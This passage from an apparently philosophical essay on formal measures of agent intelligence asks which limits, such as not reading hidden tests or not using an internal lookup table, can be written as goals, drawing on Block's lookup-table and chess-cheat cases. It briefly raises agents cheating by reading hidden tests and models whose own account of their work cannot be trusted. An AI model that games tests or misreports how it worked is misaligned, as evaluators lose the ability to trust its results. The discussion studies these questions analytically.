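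A ban usually makes an environment more complex, so the fair version gets less weight in Υ, and anyone who wants fair play to count for more has to choose different weights. The formal reward also depends on what the agent really did, but in practice a tester can score only what they detect. Zhu and Cai therefore ask for evidence of rule-following from outside the model's own account of its work.

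### Limits that no goal can contain

This rewriting doesn't work for limits on what happens inside the agent. The probability of any history is a product of terms that come alternately from the environment μ and the policy π:

μ(o₁r₁) × π(a₁ | o₁r₁) × μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) × …

In this framework, no environment can reward a program differently from a lookup table with the same policy, so "win without using an internal table" can't be a goal.

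| Limit | Can it be part of a goal? |
|---|---|
| Don't read the hidden tests | Yes, because reading them is an action |
| Don't use a calculator | Yes, if the calculator is outside the agent |
| Learn the rule from ten examples | Yes, because the history contains the examples |
| Write a proof that readers can use | Yes, if the environment includes readers |
| Answer within a minute | Only if thinking takes up rounds |
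| Don't look up the answer in an internal table | No |

Where we draw the agent's boundary affects which limits can become goals. Pressing the calculator's keys is an action that the environment can penalise if the calculator is outside the agent, but an internal step, like carrying a digit, if it is part of the agent. A language model's written reasoning can also be counted as inside or outside the agent. Testers who treat it as output can set rules for it, but those rules don't apply to the computation that produced the text.

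Rewarding an agent for how it is built does not measure its ability to achieve goals. A real environment could contain an inspector who opens the machine, and we could change the framework to allow for this by including a scan of the agent's insides in its output. The table and the program would then produce different outputs, and an environment could reward the program for its scan. But the program would earn this reward just by being built in a certain way, as a statue might win a prize for being made of bronze. The inspector would also still need a reason to prefer one design.

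Cases of cheating therefore support the process view less than they seem to. Ned Block's false chess genius wins by copying moves from another board and would lose if that were forbidden, so his case doesn't prove that we have to ask how a player wins. Block's lookup table gets no help from anyone during the conversation and breaks no rule about outward means, so supporters of the success view can't discount it in a similar way.
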